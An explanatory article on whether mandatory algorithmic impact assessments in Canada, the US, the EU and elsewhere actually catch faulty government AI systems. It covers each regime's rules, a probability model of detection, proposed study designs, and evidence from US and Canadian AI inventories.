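# Do Mandatory Algorithmic Impact Assessments Catch Failures in Government AI?

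## What an algorithmic impact assessment is and which governments require one

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured written study of whom an automated system may harm and how. An organisation carries one out before or while it uses the system. Government agencies use software to sort visa applications and to pick out benefit claimants for investigation, and a fault in such software can affect thousands of decisions before anyone complains. Canada, the United States and some other governments therefore require their agencies to assess certain systems before using them. The theory is that officials who have to write down the likely harms will notice some of them while there is still time to fix, restrict or abandon the system.

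Governments use different names for these assessments. In Canada, "Algorithmic Impact Assessment" is the name of a specific questionnaire. US federal agencies complete an "AI impact assessment". European data protection law has required a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) since 2018 for risky uses of personal data, with or without an algorithm, and the EU's AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for certain users of high-risk AI, including public bodies. The Dutch government has its own version, the FRAIA (IAMA in Dutch), which officials work through as a group discussion. All of these are AIAs in the broad sense when they assess an automated system.

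### One benefits system, from proposal to update

Suppose a Canadian federal department pays a housing benefit and wants software to score each claim by the probability that the claimant has misstated their income. Officers would investigate the highest-scoring claims. The department plans to train the model on the files of its own past investigations. The example is set in Canada because the government there has published its assessment procedure in unusual detail.

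The department must first decide whether the duty applies. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the duty applies if the software helps to make an administrative decision (one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests) and replaces or assists human judgement in doing so. The housing score qualifies even though an officer makes the final decision, because partial automation counts. The guide's examples include software that estimates the probability of fraud. A program that only checked whether applicants were over 18, where a regulation sets that age, would not need an assessment. A laboratory trial on sample data would not need one either, but a small pilot on real claimants would.

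An assistant deputy minister, the senior civil servant who runs the benefit programme, is now responsible for the assessment. In practice, a team completes the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk questions cover topics such as why the department is automating, where the data comes from, how long a wrong decision would affect someone and whether the department could reverse it. The safeguard questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy and appeals. The tool uses the answers to calculate an impact level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact), which determines what else the department has to do. The team should fill in the form at the start of the design phase, and again before launch to confirm that the answers describe the system as built. It must consult the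 department's lawyers, and should also involve the privacy office and specialists in diversity and inclusion.

Say that the housing score comes out at level III.

The questionnaire mostly records what the team knows or believes, so stronger evidence has to come from work done alongside it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 text, requires departments to develop processes before launch for testing the data and the model for unintended bias. Suppose past investigators had concentrated on recent immigrants. The old files would contain many errors by immigrants and few by anyone else, because nobody had looked for the others, and a model trained on those files would tend to give immigrants high scores. An official who knew this history might notice the problem while answering the questions about data, but one who didn't would need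 a test, such as comparing how often the model wrongly flags immigrants with how often it wrongly flags everyone else.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, at least one qualified expert must review a system at level II or III, and at least two must review one at level IV. The department chooses the reviewer, ideally from outside the department, and allows perhaps one to three months for the review. The reviewer first checks the questionnaire against the supporting documents. If a discrepancy calls for a new questionnaire, the review stops until the department has dealt with it, because a wrong impact level would lead to the wrong safeguards. The reviewer then examines the data, the model, fairness, privacy, security and several other things, and writes a report that separates minor issues from major ones, which often require substantial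 changes before launch.

The project lead drafts a response to the report, and can reject a recommendation if the response gives a reason. The assistant deputy minister considers both documents. At level III, the deputy head, who is the department's most senior civil servant, gives final approval. A level IV system must go to the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. Before the system goes live, the department must publish the final questionnaire results on the government's open data portal, along with the peer review or a plain-language summary of it.

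The department has to review and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. If the department began using the housing score on pension claims, for example, it would need a new assessment. It would not need one for routine maintenance, or for retraining that leaves the model's analytical capabilities largely unchanged. The Government of Canada says these reviews are needed because it is hard to anticipate all the risks of automated decisions while a system is still in development.

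### Assessments, audits and registers

An audit is an examination of a system by someone other than the people responsible for it. Auditors usually begin once the system is working, and they can gather their own evidence by rerunning the model, sampling its decisions or interviewing the staff who use it. An impact assessment starts as the agency's account of its own plans.

Canada's peer review falls between the two. The reviewer is supposed to be independent and may have access to the model. But the guide describes the task as assessing documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so a reviewer can read a department's bias test and find it convincing without running one. The directive treats auditing separately. Its 2023 text requires departments that buy proprietary software to keep the government's right to access and test it, and to let outside parties do the same, for an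 audit, an investigation or a court case.

The distinction affects whether the assessment or the audit gets credit for catching a failure. If auditors find a discriminatory model two years after launch, the audit has worked, but the assessment done before launch may have missed the fault or recorded it to no effect.

A register, or inventory, is a public list of the AI systems or algorithms that a government uses. It helps outsiders learn that a system exists, which is often the hardest step, but a listing does not prove that anybody has studied the system's effects. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, a running chronology of its AI policy, describes the federal AI Register as an early version that officials assembled from existing sources. Those sources included published impact assessments, but also answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests,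 so a system could enter the register without having been assessed.

### Where the idea came from

Algorithmic impact assessments follow the model of earlier environmental and privacy assessments. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and many countries have copied the practice. Privacy officials adopted the format for new databases in the 1990s, and the US Congress made privacy impact assessments compulsory for many federal systems in 2002. Both requirements are based on the idea that an agency will make a better decision if it has to write down the consequences, even if the law leaves the decision to the agency.

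In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed a framework for assessing the algorithms that public agencies use. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) likened the framework to an environmental impact assessment. It was meant to help affected communities judge whether and where such systems are acceptable.

Canadian officials had by then been drafting their own rules for about six months. The federal government launched the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019, and new systems had to comply from April 1, 2020. The Canadian scheme kept the ideas of prior study and publication but put much less weight on whether a system should be used at all. No score on the questionnaire rules a system out, and the highest level requires more safeguards and approval from a more senior official.

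### The duties as they stand in December 2026

Canada's directive was last amended on June 24, 2025, after its fourth review. The government said the changes improved transparency, senior-level accountability, and testing and monitoring. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft that officials circulated beforehand, proposed that departments test for accuracy and human rights infringements as well as bias, and keep records of complaints and of when staff overrode the system. It also dropped the section on consequences, which in the 2023 text let the Treasury Board respond to non-compliance with any measure allowed by the Financial Administration Act, the main statute on federal money and management.

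Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a blog post by a firm that sells help with these assessments, says systems that predate the amendment had a year to comply, until June 24, 2026. It also says deputy ministers must now personally authorise level II systems too, which needed no special approval under the 2023 text.

The American rule is a memorandum to agencies, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it on April 3, 2025, and it replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10. Its assessment requirement applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that some uses are high-impact, including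 deciding eligibility for benefits and detecting benefit fraud. The memorandum's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, however serious its effects. Canada's directive does not exclude such software when it stands in for an official's judgement.

For each high-impact use, the agency must complete an assessment before deployment. It must cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data and the model, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the timetable for reassessment. It must also include comments from an independent reviewer, who works in the same agency but did not help develop the system, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. Separately, the agency must test the system before deployment. If the vendor will not share its code or data, the agency must test the system another way, such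 as by sending it queries and studying the outputs.

Vought gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had these practices in place. An agency whose high-impact system does not comply must safely stop using it. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and the same official can waive a requirement in writing on the ground that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers but not the assessments themselves. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue under it if an agency skips the assessment.

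In Europe, the duty now in force comes from data protection law. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. This includes systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal effects, a category that covers much benefits software. The body that controls the data carries out the DPIA with advice from its data protection officer. The regulator sees it in advance only if a high risk would remain after the planned safeguards. The UK kept this duty after leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, changed the British rules on automated decision-making, as the Canadian law firm Fasken (2025) notes, but left the DPIA in place.

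The FRIA requirement, by contrast, is law but does not yet apply. Article 27 of the AI Act was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on July 27. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027. These systems include those controlling access to essential services. Article 27 is the last article of section 3, so no public body in the EU has to carry out a FRIA before that date.

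The AI Act as adopted in 2024 sets maximum fines for breaches of a list of articles, but Article 27 is not on the list. Even once Article 27 applies, each member state will decide the penalty for breaching it, and whether and how far its public authorities can be fined.

The Dutch FRAIA is policy rather than law. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the interior ministry, which published it in 2021. In 2022 the lower house of parliament passed a motion calling for a compulsory assessment before the government uses algorithms to make decisions about people, but a motion is a political instruction to ministers without the force of a statute. An agency that skips the FRAIA may have to explain itself to its minister or city council, but skipping it does not in itself break the law.

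Australia also sets its rules through policy. The second version of the federal government's Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government, from December 2025, phases in a mandatory impact assessment for uses that meet its criteria. New South Wales has required its agencies to use a state assessment framework since 2022, and a state committee reviews high-risk projects.

| Duty and legal form | Trigger | Who fills it in | Who reviews it | Publication | Penalty for skipping it |
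|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada:** Directive on Automated Decision-Making (binding policy, amended June 2025) | Software that makes or supports an administrative decision | The department, under an assistant deputy minister | One or more experts, at levels II to IV | Yes, before launch | No fixed penalty; the 2023 text allowed any measure under the Financial Administration Act |
| **United States:** M-25-21 (binding on agencies, April 2025) | High-impact AI | The agency | Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system | Not required; waiver summaries are public | The agency must stop using the AI; no fine |
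| **EU:** DPIA (law, since 2018) | Use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk | The body that controls the data | Data protection officer advises; regulator if a high risk remains | Not required | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover; national law decides whether public bodies pay |
| **UK:** DPIA (law, since 2018) | As in the EU | As in the EU | As in the EU | Not required | Up to £8.7 million or 2% of turnover |
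| **EU:** FRIA, AI Act Article 27 (law, applies from December 2, 2027) | Most stand-alone high-risk AI in public bodies and public services; some credit and insurance uses | The body that uses the system | No prior approval; the user notifies the market surveillance authority | Public bodies enter a summary in an EU database, which is not public for policing and migration | For national law to set |
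| **Netherlands:** FRAIA (policy, 2021) | A plan to use an algorithm that may affect fundamental rights | A mixed team in the organisation | No compulsory reviewer | Not required | None |
| **Australia, federal:** Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government (policy, second version December 2025) | AI uses that meet the policy's criteria | The agency | Officials in the agency | Not required; agencies publish a general statement on their use of AI | No fixed penalty |
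| **New South Wales:** AI Assessment Framework (state policy, since 2022) | AI that agencies develop or buy | The agency's project team | State committee, for high-risk projects | Not required | No fixed penalty |

Several of these duties can apply to a single system. A Dutch city that wanted to use the housing score from the Canadian example would have to do a DPIA today, and government policy would encourage it to do a FRAIA as well. From December 2027, the software would probably also count as high-risk under the AI Act, because that category includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. A city introducing it then would need a FRIA. Under Article 27, where a DPIA already answers part of the FRIA, the FRIA only has to complement it.

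## How to tell whether assessments catch failures

An agency can follow every one of these rules without preventing a single wrong decision. For an assessment to catch a faulty system, four things have to happen. The duty has to cover the system, and the agency has to finish the assessment before launch. The assessment then has to identify the fault, and the agency has to fix, restrict or drop the system because of it. The chance of a catch is the product of four probabilities:

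P(catch) = P(covered) × P(done | covered) × P(identified | done) × P(acted on | identified)

The vertical bar means "given that". The second term is the probability that an agency does the assessment in time, given that the duty covers the system.

As an invented example, suppose the duty covers 60% of faulty systems, agencies assess 70% of those before launch, the assessments identify the fault in half of the systems assessed, and agencies fix or stop half of the systems with identified faults. The catch rate is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.105. Although each stage succeeds at least half the time, about nine in ten faulty systems still reach the public. The catch rate can never be higher than the lowest of the four rates, which limits what any one reform can do. With these figures, even a questionnaire that identified every fault in the systems assessed would raise the catch rate only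 to 0.21.

All four terms describe only faulty systems, so they are hard to estimate from official statistics. A completion rate, for example, usually covers every system subject to the duty. If teams that skip the assessment also tend to build software carelessly, the completion rate for faulty systems will be lower than the overall rate.

It can also be hard to tell which stage failed. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required private employers and city agencies to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, which covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. But the law gives companies considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their software (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, 2026). An outsider who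 finds no audit can't tell whether the company broke the law or decided that the law didn't apply.

Jin and colleagues mainly study how an assessment can be completed without identifying failures. US forensic laboratories use software to estimate whether a suspect's DNA could be part of a mixed sample, and they have to test it before using it in casework. The researchers compared five published test reports with a 2020 standard for this work and concluded that all five could count as compliant. The standard's drafters had wanted laboratories to restrict their use of the software where it had failed, but the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. Parts of the standard require laboratories only to "address" or "consider" something, which they can do with little or no testing.

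### Why no government publishes the rate

To calculate the share of faulty systems that assessments catch, a government would have to count all its faulty systems, including those it repaired before launch and those whose faults nobody has noticed. The failures it knows about are mostly ones that the assessments missed.

When an assessment catches a failure, it leaves little public evidence. In the Canadian housing benefit example, suppose an official answering the questions about data realises that past investigators concentrated on recent immigrants. If the team retrains the model on a random sample of claims, the published questionnaire will describe the new version, and outsiders may never learn what it replaced. If the department abandons the project, it never reaches the stage where it must publish anything.

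Public databases of AI incidents don't fill this gap. They mostly record harm after it has happened and often rely on second-hand reports, according to *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a survey of auditing tools. Researchers who build their own case lists face a similar problem. In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson, Moharana and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against particular algorithms, choosing among similar cases partly by how much public documentation each had. Most of the algorithms that organisations abandoned had already been in use. This method suits a study of campaigns, but a fault that an official quietly removes at the design stage produces no campaign and few documents.

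Even a complete count of failures would need to be compared with the number of systems in use. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), estimated self-harm incidents involving chatbots rose between two periods, but chatbot use rose faster, so the harm per use fell. Governments often don't know how many AI systems they use. New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, found in 2026 that New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

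### What a short list of failures can show

Suppose a researcher could draw ten faulty systems at random, including those that agencies had stopped, and found that assessments had caught none of them. At 95% confidence, the true catch rate could still be as high as about 26%. If the rate is p, the chance of ten misses in a row is (1 − p)^10, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. If the true rate were the invented 10.5%, a researcher would see ten misses out of ten about a third of the time. It would take 29 misses out of 29 to bring the upper limit below 10%.

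Journalists, courts and auditors compile real lists from systems that hurt people, and a system usually gets onto such a list because no assessment stopped it. The list could show no catches even if assessments were stopping nine faulty systems in ten. Because the list isn't random, neither the 26% limit nor any other limit calculated this way applies to it.

Case lists are still useful for working out which of the four conditions failed each time. A well-documented failure proves that a particular stage can fail, and a single documented catch proves that the catch rate is above zero. But collecting more cases of the same kind won't establish how often either happens.

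### A study that would measure the rate

A proper detection study would start with a random sample of the systems that agencies have assessed. Independent testers would examine each system against standards fixed in advance, with access to the model, the data and past decisions. To test the housing score, they could have officers investigate a random sample of claims, regardless of score, and compare the model's error rates for immigrants and for everyone else. A second team, which had not seen the test results, would list the faults recorded in each assessment as it stood on launch day.

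The share of confirmed faults that the assessments had named is an estimate of P(identified | done). To estimate the fourth term, the researchers would need internal records showing whether the assessment led the agency to change the system. They would also need a wider sample, including systems nobody assessed, to estimate the first two terms.

Sampling live systems will underestimate the catch rate, though, because testers will find nothing to record where an assessment has already led the agency to remove a fault. Researchers could avoid this by enrolling projects at the proposal stage and testing both an early version and the final version of each. This would take several years and require agencies to cooperate throughout.

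They would also need to test many systems. Suppose that one assessed system in five has a serious fault. A sample of 100 would then contain about 20 faulty systems. If the assessments had named the fault in 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faults caught would run from about 27% to 73%, which is too wide to tell a good scheme from a poor one. If researchers tested 500 systems and the assessments had named the fault in 50 of 100 faulty ones, the interval would narrow to about 40% to 60%.

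The researchers must also decide how specific an assessment has to be to count as naming a fault, since "the data may contain bias" is true of almost any system. Unless they also count false alarms, an assessment that listed every imaginable harm would get a perfect score.

The nearest published study, which covers company filings rather than AIAs, shows how much the result depends on what counts as a match. Companies listed in the United States have to disclose risks that could matter to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the companies involved in 1,901 AI incidents had disclosed the relevant type of risk. When risks were sorted into 24 types, half of the incidents were of a type that the company had disclosed neither beforehand nor in its next filing. That share fell to 42% with seven broad categories, and to 26% when any mention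 of harm from AI counted as a match.

Allmendinger and colleagues also tested how many matches could be due to chance. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, and 45% still matched an earlier disclosure, the same share as in the real data. But the shares for individual risk types did change. Companies had disclosed 62% of system failures, against 54% by chance, but only 1% of harms to society such as disinformation, against 29% by chance. The same check would help a study of AIAs tell whether assessments anticipated specific failures or just listed many risks. But that study couldn't start from incidents, because it would miss the failures that an assessment prevented.

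Government auditors have already done a small re-check of a related kind. In December 2025, New York's comptroller reported on how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced Local Law 144. The comptroller's team checked 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had found one. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and the department's compliance reviews inaccurate, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit checked whether companies were following the law, which is easier than finding out whether their software discriminates.

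### Faults that designers avoid in advance

The formula starts with faulty systems, so it leaves out deterrence, where a designer avoids a fault because they expect to have to explain it. For example, an engineer who knows that the questionnaire includes a question about where the housing data came from might choose better data before anyone fills in the form.

This deterrent effect could be larger than the one the formula measures. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 out of every 100 systems would be faulty if there were no duty to assess. A catch rate of 10.5% would stop about two of them. If the prospect of an assessment also led designers to avoid five of the faults, 15 faulty systems would remain and agencies would catch about 1.6 of those. The duty would then prevent between six and seven failures, but a detection study would not count the five that designers avoided. Deterrence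 might also lower the measured catch rate, since designers would probably avoid the obvious faults first and the remaining ones would be harder to find.

The evidence for deterrence is thin and mostly comes from outside government AI. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers avoided automated hiring tools after Local Law 144 took effect, although the city had taken no enforcement action. They may have given up good tools along with bad ones. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that US mines had fewer injuries once their operators had to include safety records in their reports to investors. That effect came from publicity, and the American memorandum on high-impact AI doesn't require agencies to publish their assessments.

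Researchers could measure deterrence in government by comparing the fault rate in systems designed shortly before assessments became mandatory with the rate in those designed shortly after. This would require the same expensive testing as the detection study.

### What researchers have found so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that measures how often government AIAs catch faults. Researchers have pointed out this gap since at least 2021, when Watkins, Moss and colleagues wrote in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that empirical evidence was lacking on how, or whether, AIAs would become effective. They also warned that an assessment does not by itself reduce the harms it identifies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's AI Register, describes the effectiveness of impact assessments as dependent on institutional incentives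 and how organisations carry them out.

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) asked 38 university students to play the staff of a company that had developed a realistic video chatbot. In one 80-minute class, each team worked through one of three assessment forms, including Canada's. Half of the students changed their minds about which issue was most urgent. They also tended to pick up the concerns that their form mentioned. Five students added stereotyping to their main worries, for example, and all five had used Microsoft's form. One student who used the Canadian form complained that no question made the team think about which groups the system could harm disproportionately. The results suggest that the choice of questions affects what people notice. But the chatbot was imaginary, with no actual faults to find, so the study couldn't measure a detection rate, and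 Johnson and Heidari say that it is no replacement for research in real organisations.

More recently, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied documents that governments really use. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, they analysed 39 fact sheets that vendors had completed about AI systems for US local governments, and interviewed 19 people who write or use such fact sheets. Officials wanted the fact sheets for checking products before purchase, but vendors often treated them as marketing, and the answers often lacked the detail about design and testing that officials needed. An agency that copies such answers into its own impact assessment will have trouble identifying a fault, however carefully it fills in the form.

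There is more evidence on the last term in the formula, whether organisations act on what an examination finds, but it is about audits. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic papers, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. Only some of these audits led to any change. Journalists' audits had the most effect, and one helped to abolish an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that had favoured rich, urban patients. Audits tended to achieve more when they named a specific target and made specific demands. Whether the audit came before or after launch mattered less than its goals, its scope and how the auditors communicated the results.

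These findings have their own selection problem, because the journalism came from two of the most prominent outlets in the field, and the effects of academic audits are often unclear when they first appear. Still, they are not encouraging for AIAs, in which an agency mostly reports to itself. Birhane and colleagues note that internal auditors can struggle to persuade their own organisations to act, even with early access to a system. Outside attention can work much faster. Johnson and colleagues recount that Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment, and decided to halt it two weeks after an Associated Press story. Few impact assessments could prompt a story like that, because Canada's is the only duty now in force in the table above that requires agencies to publish the results.

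## Which systems have to be assessed

The first term in the formula, P(covered), depends on how a government words its rule and on who applies it. In the United States and Canada, the agency that wants to use a system also decides whether the system needs an assessment. It makes that decision early, when officials know least about how the system will behave.

### The American tests

A US agency must do an impact assessment only if its software counts as AI and the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people. Both tests are open to a wide range of interpretations.

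Officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) think the definition of AI keeps changing, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2023, agencies had to list every regression model they used, however simple, but in 2024 they no longer had to. (Regression is a standard statistical method for predicting one quantity from others.) A simple fraud score built by regression could therefore drop off the list even if its code hadn't changed.

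The "principal basis" test is newer. The Biden administration's safeguards applied where AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The change matters for software like the housing score in the Canadian example. A ranked list of claims certainly influences which claimants officers investigate, but an agency could argue that the list isn't a principal basis for cutting anyone's benefit, because an officer gathers evidence before any cut. M-25-21 presumes that benefit fraud detection is high-impact, but an agency can decide that the presumption doesn't hold for its system.

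Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, called the test "extremely narrow as a definition" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, said in the same article that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all, and that the current wording may confuse some officials and give others a loophole.

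The test is also hard to apply before launch, because how far a score determines the outcome depends on how often officers go against it, and an agency can learn that only by tracking decisions once the system is in use. M-25-21 requires monitoring only for high-impact systems, so an agency that classes a score as advisory at the start may never collect the figures that would show the classification was wrong.

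### Security, research and pilots

These tests do not cover some AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* excludes national security systems, the intelligence agencies, and basic and applied research from the annual inventory. The research exemption does not apply if the agency wants to develop an application for its own use, or if the AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals.

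The Pentagon doesn't have to submit an inventory either. But it does have to report any waivers of the safeguards for high-impact AI, so the assessment requirement must cover some of its systems, even though the public has no list of them.

Pilots are a larger category. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were in a pilot or an earlier stage. Agencies must list these uses in the inventory, but must answer its questions about testing and impact assessment only for fully deployed systems that they have rated high-impact. Small trials can still affect real claimants, and Canada, unlike the United States, does not exempt such trials.

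### What agencies reported for 2025

The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Each entry is a "use case", meaning AI applied to a particular purpose. Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. FedScoop reported that another 110 are in a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not". Agencies exempted these uses even though the memorandum had presumed them to be high-impact, about one for every four they labelled high-impact.

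High-impact uses made up 12.3% of the 2025 inventory. In 2024, the Biden administration's equivalent labels covered 351 uses, or 16.5%. Much of the fall came from a change in NASA's reporting rather than a looser rule. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it had started to report research projects, and only one of its uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%. The growth of the inventory is also uncertain. Brookings puts it at 69% and Government Executive at 105%, because they start from different totals for 2024.

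Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Agencies had flagged 207 of these in 2024 as affecting rights or safety. In 2025, they labelled 175 of the 207 (85%) high-impact, but not the other 32. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. One of the downgraded tools uses machine learning to sort threats for FBI field offices. Agencies explained more than half of the downgrades by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses that had not been flagged in 2024 gained a high-impact label, including some in medical diagnosis and health care billing.

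This evidence suggests that the new test exempted some systems from assessment but still covered most of them. However, the comparison can't account for 144 of the 351 uses that agencies flagged in 2024, because they had no match in 2025. Agencies presumably retired some and renamed others, and the method can't detect a system that an agency both renamed and downgraded. The comparison also uses the inventory as agencies first submitted it or soon afterwards, and several agencies removed high-impact labels around the April 2026 compliance deadline.

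A label can stay the same and still be wrong. Brookings found that two parts of the Department of Homeland Security rated similar uses differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement rated a use as not high-impact whenever the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis for action. At the Department of Justice, two offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has been used in deciding who is eligible for early release. One office rated it high-impact and the other did not, so at least one rating is wrong if both entries describe the same use.

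### What the IRS left off its list

An agency can't classify a system that its AI officials don't know about. GAO examined the IRS's internal AI inventory from June 2025, which listed 126 active uses. The public could have seen at most 61 of these, because the IRS had marked the other 65 as sensitive or as exempt research.

Some tools were missing even from the internal list. The IRS had not listed the AI involved in the work of ID.me, a company it pays to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. It had also left out several tools that its criminal investigators use to gather online information and build cases. The IRS required staff to report all unclassified AI, but its 2025 policy did not explicitly say that this included contractors' AI or law enforcement tools. The officials responsible for the missing tools knew the IRS had an AI governance process but hadn't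 realised it applied to them.

An assessment could matter for uses like these. OMB presumes that several kinds of law enforcement AI are high-impact, and a fault in identity checks could lock taxpayers out of their accounts. GAO didn't test the tools for errors, so its report is evidence of a gap in coverage but not of harm. The report also can't be used to calculate an omission rate, because the auditors found the missing tools through documents and interviews and may have missed others. The IRS had run some keyword searches but had not reviewed all its existing contracts for AI, and a procurement official said that thousands of contracting documents remained unexamined. Keyword searches can miss AI because contracts often describe the result the agency wants without mentioning the technology.

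Other systems were added to the inventory late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool to identify employees or other users who might be a threat to its systems, and added it to the inventory in June 2025. Another 43 uses had begun before the first public inventory in August 2022 but did not appear on the internal inventory until 2023 or later.

A single entry can also hide a change of purpose. The IRS developed one model to choose tax returns for research audits, and two other units then used it to choose taxpayers for ordinary compliance audits. All three uses shared one entry. GAO wanted separate entries so that the IRS could consider each use's risks and whether it was high-impact. IRS officials disagreed, saying the three uses had a similar goal.

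The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, and a new policy in February 2026 explained when contractors' AI is subject to the rules.

### Canada's five conditions

The Canadian directive covers more kinds of software than the American memorandum but fewer kinds of institution. The housing score met three of the directive's conditions: it would contribute to an administrative decision, assist human judgement and run on real cases. Under the Government of Canada's scope guide, the user must also be one of the roughly 97 departments that the directive covers, and must have developed, bought or significantly modified the system after April 1, 2020.

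None of the five conditions depends on whether the software is AI or how much weight an official gives its output. A tool that filters job applicants' CVs is covered, and so is one that summarises a client's file for the officer deciding the case. The guide also counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. The housing score would therefore qualify even if officers gathered all the evidence themselves afterwards, whereas in the United States that might exempt it from the duty.

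Substantial parts of the federal government fall outside the directive. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes and pays out several benefits, because of the agency's founding statute. It also excludes national security systems, although the guide asks departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. Departments can also apply to a federal review board for an exception.

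Officials still have to judge which systems are in scope. Software that sorts applications by age or province, as a law prescribes, is out of scope, but software that sorts them by a machine-generated measure of complexity is in scope. The Treasury Board's staff will advise departments that ask, but departments don't have to consult them, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), a World Privacy Forum article.

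### Why 28 assessments for 409 systems is not a compliance rate

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences*, by Das and colleagues, analyses all 409 systems in the register, from 42 federal organisations. The government has published far fewer impact assessments. Kaye counted 22 in August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

At least six more have appeared since then. One was published on the Open Government Portal in November 2024 for Remote Reporting, a border agency programme that uses a smartphone app and facial recognition. The federal police added theirs that December, for software that transcribes and translates recordings. In 2025 the employment department added two, covering help with student loan repayments and the Temporary Foreign Worker Program, and the immigration department added one for facial recognition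 in passport processing. The sixth, from March 2026, covers a search tool for pay advisers, described in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay*. Unless departments have withdrawn some of the earlier ones, that makes at least 28.

Dividing 28 by 409 gives about 7%, but most of the systems in the other 93% may not need a published assessment. About 44% of the registered systems were still in development, and a department can publish its final assessment at any time before launch. About 39%, or roughly 160 systems, were in production. Some of those are probably too old to be covered, as the federal government has used AI for decades, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Others belong to bodies outside the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency, for instance, doesn't have to assess its registered system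 that searches billions of records and access logs for signs of fraud.

Many of the remaining systems translate, transcribe, search or help staff write code, and have no part in decisions about anyone. Only 21% of the entries list personal information among the data used, though another 24% don't specify their data. The register also describes 86% of the systems as tools for government employees, but being an internal tool doesn't exempt a system from assessment. For example, officers use the Temporary Foreign Worker Program's software when reviewing employers' applications, and the department has published an assessment of it.

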